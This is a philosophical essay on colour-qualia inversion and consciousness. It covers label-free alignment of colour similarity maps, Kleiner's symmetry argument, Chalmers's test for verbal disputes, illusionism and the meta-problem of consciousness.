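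Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, propose that an experience feels as it does because of the parts and relations within it, not because of its relations to other experiences. The experience of visual space, for instance, consists of regions that include, overlap and join one another. If red and green each had an inner structure of this kind, it might still distinguish them on a perfectly even circle. But Grasso and colleagues admit that colours are hard to introspect and that their account of such qualities is at an early stage. It does not yet offer a description of red that Ann could give Ben.

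### Why real colours are harder to swap

Real colour space is less even than a circle. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Dark blue still looks blue, while dark yellow looks olive or brown. Suppose that Carol's blue and yellow are swapped but her experience of brightness is normal. A lemon would have to look to her like a very light, very vivid blue, which other people never experience. If it looked pale blue instead, she would judge lemons less vivid than other people do, and careful questioning could reveal the difference.

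*Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* mentions another source of unevenness. Hues whose cone signals are equally far from grey do not necessarily look equally saturated. A circle of hues on a map of those signals may therefore bulge on a map of how colours look.

Afterimages, the patches of colour people see after staring at something, are also less regular than the circle suggests. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* reports experiments in which people described the afterimage of red as blue and the afterimage of green as purple or pink. Swapping red and green while leaving blue unchanged would disturb this pattern. However, an afterimage shows which experience follows another, not how similar the two are, so this evidence counts against the swap only if the structure includes such sequences.

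These asymmetries make it unlikely that anyone could have a large inversion of normal colour vision without some difference in how they compare colours. They do not exclude a slight inversion, whose effects might be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between people, or an inversion in a creature whose colours form an even circle. Someone could also ask whether a person might have the same lopsided structure of colours as other humans, but with qualities that nobody else has ever experienced. A structuralist has to say that this is impossible, but the asymmetries do not prove it.

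### Matching colours without their names

Researchers usually compare two people's colour maps by assuming that the point for a red sample on one map corresponds to the point for the same sample on the other, which is part of what Locke questioned. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, avoided the assumption by removing the labels and looking for the best fit between the maps.

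The researchers collected judgements online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported that they were colour-blind, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. Nobody judged more than 162 pairs, so they combined the answers of 128 people to make each map. They repeated every comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

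The computer saw only the distances within each map. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between colours i and j on the first map, and D′ₖₗ the distance between colours k and l on the second. Let Γᵢₖ be the weight the computer gives to matching i with k. In its basic form, the method looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

If Γ matches red with green and orange with yellowish green, for example, the sum stays small only if red is about as far from orange on the first map as green is from yellowish green on the second. A perfect match scores zero. Only after choosing the weights did the researchers put the labels back and check how often each colour had found its own counterpart:

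| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with typical colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Both colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The mixed comparison failed although the two kinds of map were fairly alike, with a correlation of 0.66 between their distances in one example. The researchers think it failed because reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind map but far apart on the other.

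These results also suggest that normal colour space has no exact symmetry that moves colours far from their places. If it did, a mapping that swapped, for example, red and green would fit as well as the correct one, and the computer would often have chosen it. The computer usually found the right colour, or a few close candidates that included it, without using colour names.

However, the maps are group averages, and one person with unusual colours would hardly affect an average of 128 people. The team said in a University of Tokyo press release that they could not draw conclusions about individual differences. They estimate that doing so would require more than 4,000 judgements from each participant. Individual maps may be possible with fewer colours. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, made a separate map for each participant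 from judgements about 58 colours and used it to predict that participant's other answers.

Kawakita and colleagues describe matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They point to their earlier paper, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), in which the colour similarities produced by large language models matched those of people with typical vision, but they do not conclude that the models see colours. Gloria Marmor's study showed that people born blind can also learn from conversation which colours are alike.

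Neither example is a problem for structuralists. They claim that experiences are the same if they are related in the same way, and a set of answers about colours is not a set of experiences. But the examples show that researchers cannot establish that someone has colour experiences just by collecting her similarity judgements. Researchers have to assume that she has them before using the map to describe what they are like.

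Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, raise a related objection to a study comparing the colour maps of children and adults. Models of colour signals early in the visual system can account well for such maps, so the judgements could reflect processing at many levels, and the task cannot isolate whatever is specific to qualia. They also reproduced the study's apparent age differences by adding random errors to the adults' ratings. The point about levels of processing also applies to the work of Kawakita and colleagues, who acknowledge that conceptual knowledge may also influence people's judgements.

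Allen objects to the hypothesis that two people's colour experiences are identical if and only if they have the same overall structure. Under this hypothesis, a difference in one part of the structure changes the relations throughout it, so someone who sees red differently must also see every other colour differently. A colour-blind man who confuses red and green but easily distinguishes blue from yellow would then experience blue differently from everyone else. This requirement seems too strict. A structuralist could say instead that experiences are alike to the extent that their relations are alike, and that the man's blue is very like other people's, but would then have to give up the simple claim that two experiences are either the same or different.

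### What comparisons might leave out

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, turns the problem of symmetry into a general argument about what science can study. He calls an aspect of experience non-collatable if there is no reasonable method for establishing whether two people have the same one, and he defines qualia as all such aspects. Applied to colour, his argument runs roughly like this:

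1. No reasonable method can establish whether two people have the same colour experience.
2. People can nevertheless agree on how colour experiences are related, for example that orange is more like red than like green.
3. Each person is therefore free to choose any labels for her colour experiences that respect these relations.
4. Ordinary science can refer only to what stays the same whichever labels people choose.
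5. So if two labels can change places without disturbing any relation, ordinary science cannot say which of the two experiences a person is having.

Kleiner groups together all the labels that a symmetry could exchange. On the hue circle, red's group contains every hue, because some rotation takes red to each of them. If Ann reports that she is seeing red, Ben therefore cannot work out from the structure alone which hue she is seeing. But if she reports seeing red and then green, he can work out that her two hues are opposites, because no rotation or reflection can turn opposites into neighbours.

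In a space without symmetries, each group would contain just one label. Kleiner accepts that scientists might then be able to study some individual qualia with ordinary methods. If real colour space is as asymmetrical as it appears, his argument may place very little about human colour beyond the reach of science, although it could still apply to other sensations with more symmetrical spaces.

The first premise is open to dispute. Kleiner says that even if similar groups of cells are active in two people's brains, this has no obvious connection with how blue looks to each of them. A physicalist who identifies the look of blue with a brain process will disagree, since on that view comparing the processes is comparing the experiences. Anyone using Kleiner's argument against such a physicalist would first have to defend the premise.

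Kleiner proposes going beyond the groups with theories that connect individual experiences with physical states before grouping the labels together. Such a theory would have to remain valid when people change their labels, just as general relativity remains valid when physicists change their coordinates. But evidence for it would still have to come from people's reports and their brains. If researchers cannot use reports to tell two experiences in a group apart, they will need some other reason to connect a brain state with one rather than the other.

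Structuralists respond that if swapping red and green preserves every relation, the two labellings describe the same experiences in different words. Kleiner disagrees. He holds that there is a fact, for the person herself, about which of the exchangeable experiences she has, even though she can't share it. But he also says that the statement "my colour experience is equal to yours" can't reasonably be called true or false. This makes the extra fact hard to specify. It can't be that Ann has the experience Ben has when he looks at grass, because Kleiner has ruled out that comparison.

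Ann could try to specify the fact using her own past. If she woke up to find that grass looked red, she would notice a change, even if all the distances between her colours that day were normal. But she would notice it by comparing today's grass with yesterday's. The two should be 0 degrees apart on her hue circle, and they now seem to be 180 degrees apart. No symmetry can turn a distance of 0 into a distance of 180, so a structuralist who includes remembered colours in the space can describe what has happened to her. As in Dennett's neurosurgery cases, she may not know whether her colours or her memories have changed, but both possibilities concern how today's experiences relate to earlier ones.

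Ann and Ben share no memory that could connect their colours in this way. A structuralist concludes from this that if their colours have the same structure, there is no further question about whether Ann's red is Ben's red or his green. Someone who believes in private qualities says that there is a further question but that nobody can answer it. Both sides can agree about every distance on both maps and every report that Ann and Ben could give.

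## Whether the dispute is only about words

A structuralist and a believer in private qualities can agree about every comparison Ann and Ben make between colours and still disagree about whether Ann's red might be Ben's green. This may be only a verbal dispute, in which the two sides use a word differently. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), proposes a way to detect such disputes.

### Banning the contested word

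The standard example of a dispute that is only about words comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

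Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. It is often hard to find out what people mean, so he suggests a test that avoids the question:

1. Ban the suspect word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, and not just verbally.
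3. Check that this disagreement is part of the original one. Roughly, if the parties came to agree about the new sentence, they should also come to agree about the old one.

If the two sides can find a sentence that they disagree about and that doesn't use the disputed word, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. For example, people who disagree about whether a butler is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he poisoned the soup. If the two sides can't find such a sentence, the dispute is probably verbal. People arguing over whether Pluto is a planet, for instance, may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else.

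We need to apply the test to particular opponents because the result depends on who is arguing. Chalmers notes that one pair of philosophers arguing about free will may disagree about moral responsibility, while another pair may agree about responsibility and only mean different things by "free will."

When a word has rival definitions, Chalmers replaces it with a numbered word for each. Let "qualia-1" stand for the ways experiences feel, and "qualia-2" for properties of experience that are intrinsic, ineffable, private and directly apprehensible. Tye finds it hard to deny that there are qualia-1, and Dennett denies that there are qualia-2. So far they have not disagreed. But Dennett and de Léon still disagree without the word "qualia", in the case of the coffee taster Chase:

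- De Léon can say, "Either coffee tastes to Chase as it did six years ago or it doesn't, even if nobody can find out which."
- Dennett can say, "Once we know about every change in Chase's nerves, memories and reactions, there may be no further answer about the taste."

People use phrases like "tastes to Chase" in everyday conversation without any theory of qualia. So the two men seem to disagree about more than a technical term, even though Dennett might object that the phrase has simply replaced the banned word.

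Nagel and Hacker can likewise state their disagreement without the phrase "what it is like". Nagel can say that a zoologist who knew everything about a bat's body and behaviour might still be unable to form an accurate idea of its experiences. Hacker can answer that someone who knows what the bat perceives, enjoys and avoids already has an accurate idea of them. Hacker's objections to the grammar of Nagel's phrase no longer apply, but the two still disagree. Part of their disagreement may still be verbal, because "an accurate idea" could mean one that lets the zoologist predict what the bat will do, or one that lets him imagine using sonar. Even if they agree that he can predict the bat's behaviour but can't imagine using sonar, they can still disagree about whether he is missing a fact.

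Banning "ineffable" makes a bigger difference. A person who says that the smell of coffee is ineffable has to choose among claims such as these:

- English has no expression for the smell.
- No description would enable someone who had never smelled anything like coffee to imagine the smell accurately.
- There is a truth about the smell that no sentence in any possible language states.

English has the expression "the smell of coffee", so the first claim is false. Most philosophers on either side could accept the second, at least for human beings as they are now. They disagree only about the third, which Searle and Moore would reject and a believer in strong ineffability would accept. If one person says that coffee is indescribable and another says that it's easy to describe because it smells of coffee, their dispute may be only verbal. But anyone who moves from the second claim to the third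 is relying on a further assumption, which the word "ineffable" makes easy to miss.

### A quarrel about the word "for"

Gottlieb (2018) argued in *Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness* that one of the main disputes between theories of consciousness is verbal. Higher-order theorists, such as David Rosenthal, hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of it. On their view, if Michael consciously sees a tree, he must also be aware of seeing it. First-order theorists, such as Ned Block, deny this. Both sides accept Nagel's formula that a state is conscious if and only if there is something it is like for the person to be in it.

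By combining the formula with the higher-order principle, Gottlieb arrived at the sentence he thought they disagreed about. It says that a mental state is like something for its subject only if the subject is aware of the state. He distinguished two readings of "is like something for its subject":

- On the affective reading, the subject feels some way as a result of being in the state.
- On the operator reading, the state seems some way to the subject.

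The sentence is trivially true on the operator reading, because a state cannot seem any way to a person who is wholly unaware of it. Gottlieb thought higher-order theorists meant this reading, because they often stress the word "for" as though it proved their case. He thought both sides would call the sentence false on the affective reading. A man can feel angry, for instance, and not realise it until a friend points out how he is behaving. Each side would then speak truly in its own language.

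The dispute is clearest in cases of visual extinction, which results from damage to the parietal lobe. Patients can report an object on either side when it appears alone, but miss the one on their impaired side when two appear together. Block discusses a patient, GK, who cannot report a face on his left. Block thinks GK may experience the face without being able to know that he does, and that the experience is still GK's because it lies in his visual field. Rosenthal answers that there is nothing it is like for GK to see the face. He adds that there is something it is like to be a table, if this means only having the usual features of tables, but that this is not what Nagel meant.

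Gottlieb tried Chalmers's test and found no satisfactory replacement for the disputed sentence. The two camps do not divide neatly over which animals are conscious, which brain areas matter, or whether there is an explanatory gap. He suggested that they were negotiating over how people ought to use the word "conscious". Similarly, two radio guests might agree about every race the horse Secretariat won and still argue about whether he was an athlete. Such arguments can be worthwhile, because people treat those they call athletes differently.

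Farrell (2020), in *Commentary on Gottlieb's 'Verbal Disputes …'*, objected that Gottlieb had chosen the wrong sentence. He said the theorists disagree about when there is something it is like for a person *to be in* a state, not about when the state is like something for her. He compared these similar-looking phrases to "A mile takes some time for Kyle" and "There is some time it takes for Kyle to walk a mile", which are not interchangeable. He also argued that higher-order theorists should avoid the operator reading as Gottlieb used it. If a conscious state has to seem some way to the person, she needs a conscious experience of it, which must in turn seem some way to her, and so on without end.

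Josh Weisberg, a higher-order theorist, defended his side in the comments on *Symposium on Joseph Gottlieb's "Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness"*. He said higher-order theorists derive their view from the principle that people are aware of their conscious states, not from Nagel's phrase, which they discuss only when critics accuse them of leaving experience out.

By then Gottlieb had withdrawn his conclusion that the dispute is verbal, for a different reason (*Reply to Commentators*, 2020). He had assumed higher-order theorists would agree that a person can feel some way because of a state she is unaware of, since Rosenthal says that unconscious states can have the same qualities as conscious ones. Gottlieb now thought these qualities might determine only how the state would feel if she became aware of it, as the film in a switched-off projector determines what would appear on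 the screen. Higher-order theorists could then say that the face on GK's left does not make him feel anything, and Block could say that it does, so they would disagree about GK without using Nagel's phrase.

Assaf Weksler replied in the symposium's comments that the question about GK was substantive, but that the general dispute was still verbal because everyone accepts that people can have feelings, such as anger, without being aware of them. Gottlieb answered that much depends on what "feeling" means. He seems to be right, so the test may only move the ambiguity from the banned phrase to the word that replaces it.

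### The explanatory gap in plain words

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compared the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres with the statement that heat is the motion of molecules. C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry some pain signals, and philosophers use them to stand for whatever process pain turns out to be. The philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that statements like these, if true, could not have been false, yet both seem as though they could have been.

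We can explain away the impression that heat could exist without moving molecules. Someone who tries to imagine this is really imagining something else that feels hot. The explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Levine argues in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* that the usual distinction between how things appear and how they are does not apply to conscious states. Kripke concluded that pain is not a brain process. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine shared Kripke's intuition but drew a conclusion only about what we can explain.

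Levine's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Science explains how moving molecules do everything we expect heat to do, such as boil water.
2. It could also explain how the firing of C-fibres does everything we expect pain to do, such as make people pull their hands away from a stove.
3. But pain also feels a certain way, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel like that and not some other way.
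4. Therefore, identifying pain with the firing of C-fibres leaves something unexplained, whereas identifying heat with the motion of molecules does not.

Levine says that once we understand how molecules play the role of heat, "there is nothing more we need to understand" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). With pain, he says, we can still ask "why pain should feel the way it does" (quoted in Polger and Sufka).

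None of the premises contains "qualia", "ineffable" or "what it is like". The argument also doesn't depend on a failure of description, since people can describe things they can't explain. Polger and Sufka state the puzzle in terms of sensations, asking why a sensation could not depend on different activity in the nerves. In everyday English, the question is why the activity hurts rather than tickles.

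But Levine's question cannot be asked if we also ban "feel", "sensation", "hurt" and "tickle". We can then ask only why the firing of C-fibres makes people wince, complain and avoid stoves, which neuroscience can hope to answer. Levine would say that this changes the subject, while a critic would say that every question worth asking remains.

Sarıhan (2023), in *Deflating the Hard Problem of Consciousness by Multiplying Explanatory Gaps*, raises a similar question about the colours of objects. If colours are in the things we see and not in our minds, we can ask why a leaf's physical properties make it green rather than red or colourless. Sarıhan argues that if there are such gaps throughout the physical world, the one between brain and mind is less special. This version does not mention experience, but it relies on a technical notion of a quality, as a property that is not structural, relational,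 dispositional or quantitative. A person who thinks that being green is just a way of reflecting light will deny that the leaf has any such property, so the disagreement is now about "quality" instead of "qualia".

### Too basic to define, or empty

Chalmers recognises that banning words can go too far. Suppose two people disagree about whether mice are conscious. If they give up the word "conscious", they can argue about whether mice have experiences. If they give up "experience" too, they can argue about whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. Once they have given up all such terms, they may agree about everything that happens in a mouse's brain and body, and have no words left to state their disagreement.

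Chalmers denies that their dispute must then be verbal. He thinks they may have reached bedrock, a concept so basic that nobody can clarify disputes about it in more basic terms. He compares it to "ought". Two people may agree about the motives behind a lie and all its effects but disagree about whether the liar ought to have told it, and their disagreement hardly seems to be only about a word. He accepts that people can seldom appeal to bedrock. For example, if two people know everything else about a vehicle and still disagree about whether it is a car, their dispute is verbal.

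Dennett does not think that consciousness is bedrock. Chalmers reports Dennett's view that once we have settled what a creature can discriminate and report, and what it can think about its own states, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Another critic might say that no concept is more basic than the rest, because we explain "conscious" by "see" and "feel" as readily as we explain them by "conscious". Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against this critic and no foolproof way of identifying bedrock. He looks for concepts that resist analysis and keep turning up in the analyses of other concepts.

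An empty word would resist analysis too. Suppose two people argue about whether Tuesdays are blorish, and can explain "blorish" only as "having blor". If we ban both words, they will have nothing left to disagree about, just like the people arguing about mice. In *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Niikawa (2021) follows Mandik in raising this objection to "what it is like", arguing that if the phrase is technical and nobody explains it further, a definition of consciousness that relies on it is empty.

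A word can still have meaning when people cannot define it. Few people could define "red", but those who have learned it from examples mostly agree about new ones. "Experience" does well by this standard. Given Schwitzgebel's examples, people can classify a toothache as an experience and hair growth as something else. They disagree about whether snails and robots have experiences, but most useful words have doubtful cases. The notion of an intrinsic taste, which could stay the same however a person's reactions to it change, does much worse. Dennett's coffee tasters were supposed to be clear examples of such tastes staying the same or changing, but people cannot agree about them.

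Chalmers's view makes this standard harder to apply. Suppose one well-informed community says only humans are conscious, and another says flies are too. We would normally suspect that they meant different things by the word. Chalmers thinks that if "conscious" expresses a bedrock concept, they may mean the same thing and one community may be wrong. That is possible, but it removes one of the main ways to check whether people share a meaning. Anyone who appeals to a bedrock concept should at least be able to point to some clear cases.

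Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, defends a related limit. Love uses Nagel's contrast between scientific description and a subject's point of view to argue that no improvement in scientific language will capture experience. On this view, a science of consciousness makes no more sense than a science of the meaning of life. But Love allows that people can talk about experience in a "subjective" language, so the argument does not establish strong ineffability even if it is right. It doesn't refute physicalism either, because it draws on Donald Davidson's view that mental descriptions do not reduce to physical ones even when they describe physical events.

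### A word with a meaning but no object

A word can have no meaning, have a vague meaning, or have a clear meaning but apply to nothing. Only in the third case is it true to say that the thing does not exist. "Blorish" has no meaning, so "Tuesdays are blorish" is neither true nor false. "Bald" is vague because it has borderline cases, but some men are certainly bald. "Unicorn" has a clear meaning, so we can truly say that there are no unicorns.

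Illusionists think that words for the felt qualities of experience, like the word "unicorn", have a meaning but refer to nothing real. Niikawa quotes Frankish's statement that experiences do not really have "qualitative, 'what-it's-like' properties". Frankish thinks this claim is true, so he cannot also say that the words are meaningless.

Many philosophers find illusionism absurd. Niikawa quotes Katalin Balog, who says that it contradicts our awareness of our own minds, and Martine Nida-Rümelin, who thinks that illusionists deny only their own distorted idea of consciousness, not consciousness itself.

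Niikawa also suspects that the dispute is verbal. He asked, for each of several definitions of phenomenal consciousness, whether anyone could reasonably doubt that anything fits it. If a headache is conscious just because having it feels some way to the person, nobody can reasonably doubt that there are conscious headaches. But people can reasonably doubt that there are any conscious states if such states must be ineffable and intrinsic by definition. He found no definition for which the two sides disagreed about whether doubt was reasonable, and concluded that they were talking about different things.

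He also distinguishes properties that define a thing from properties that people merely attribute to it. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". When physicists split the atom, they concluded that atoms have parts, not that there were no atoms, because they no longer meant "uncuttable" by the word. If someone defines a "quale" as ineffable, and nothing is ineffable, then there are no qualia in her sense. But most coffee drinkers identify the smell of coffee by sniffing and only then say that nobody can describe it, so the smell would still exist if they were wrong.

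In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, Papineau reaches a similar verdict about a narrower dispute. Illusionists and a posteriori physicalists agree that everything is physical. Illusionists add that a conscious state would have to be something more than physical, so there are none, while a posteriori physicalists say conscious states exist and are physical. Papineau thinks the two sides differ only about how to make an indeterminate term precise, and that they should stop looking for arguments to settle it. His view is plausible because the two sides agree so completely about what exists. It would not apply to a dispute between an illusionist and Chalmers, who could both stop using the word "conscious" and still disagree about whether everything is physical.

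Earp (2012), in *I can't get no (epistemic) satisfaction*, objects to Dennett's comparison of qualia with *élan vital*. People posited that life force to explain things such as growth, but Earp says nobody posits qualia to explain anything. People know of qualia from experience, and qualia are what needs explaining. Earp also criticises Chalmers for treating experience as a basic feature of the universe, like mass, because assuming that something exists does not explain it. The objection to Dennett works for qualia in the broad sense, since Earp defines them as experience itself, but not for the four traditional properties, which are part of a theory about experience.

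The critics in this debate therefore make different charges:

| Critic | Target | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker | "There is something it is like", in Nagel's use | It makes no sense |
| Wittgenstein | The diarist's private sign "S" | It has no meaning |
| Mandik | "Qualia", "phenomenal" and similar terms | Nobody has given them a definite meaning |
| Papineau | "Conscious", as physicalists dispute it | Its meaning is not precise enough to settle the dispute |
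| Frankish | "Qualia" in the classic sense | It means something that does not exist |

Dennett's position is harder to classify. He seems to be saying that the idea of a quale lacks a definite meaning when he argues that it settles nothing about Chase's coffee, but he also says that there are no qualia, which treats them as unreal. He can consistently say both if he means different things by the word. It has enough meaning for his denial to be true when it is defined by the four properties, but the everyday idea of a taste leaves open whether our reactions are part of it.

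### Why people think experience is indescribable

An illusionist needs to explain why so many people believe in qualities that do not exist. Chalmers calls this the meta-problem of consciousness. The hard problem is to explain why physical processes give rise to experience, and the meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. The meta-problem should be easier to solve, because a solution has to account only for what people say and do, including their claim that nobody can describe how coffee smells.

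*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* discusses an answer that Andy Clark and colleagues gave in 2019. They think the brain constantly estimates the causes of its sensory signals. It is very confident about intermediate estimates, such as redness or pain, because it would have been dangerous to doubt the redness of a predator's beak. It is more flexible about what causes them. A person looking at a fountain can wonder whether it contains water or vodka, or whether she is dreaming, while it still looks the same to her. People who notice this begin to treat the look as a mysterious thing in its own right.

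In the 2025 paper, Chrisantha Fernando and his colleagues think that this leaves out why people talk about qualia. They propose that humans evolved a drive to share their inner states, perhaps partly because infants needed care from adults other than their parents. They cite Oliver Sacks's description of Joseph, a deaf boy who reached age eleven without language and seemed to yearn for one. Apes, by contrast, do not invent words for new feelings, even after people teach them to use symbols. Normally an explanation succeeds if the hearer grasps the relevant pattern, but people want to be understood so completely that no explanation of how an experience feels will satisfy them.

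Joseph's case is evidence of a strong wish to communicate, but it isn't evidence that this wish produces a belief in qualia. The proposal may also explain too much, since a person can badly want others to understand her political opinions without thinking they contain something indescribable. Sarıhan suggests that people are puzzled because they can't derive facts about qualities, such as green, from facts about anything else. This would explain why colours and pains seem more mysterious than thoughts.

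Suppose an account of this kind correctly explains, without appealing to any indescribable fact, why people call the smell of coffee indescribable. People would then say this whether or not there was such a fact, so their saying it would not be evidence for one. Jackson gave up his argument about Mary for a similar reason. There might still be such a fact, just as a man who believes it is raining in Lima because he dreamed it might be right, but in both cases the belief would need a better reason.

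Someone who believes in indescribable facts can reply that her evidence is the smell of coffee itself, not what people say about it. We can accept that she smells coffee. But the account would also explain why she thinks the smell involves a fact that no language could state, and smelling the coffee again gives her no separate reason to think so.

The modest claim that words fall short fares better, because the 2025 proposal relies on it. Fernando and his colleagues therefore disagree with Dennett and other illusionists, who hold that there is no difference between judging that something is pink and really seeming to see pink. If the proposal is right, coffee drinkers who complain that their descriptions leave a lot out are correct.
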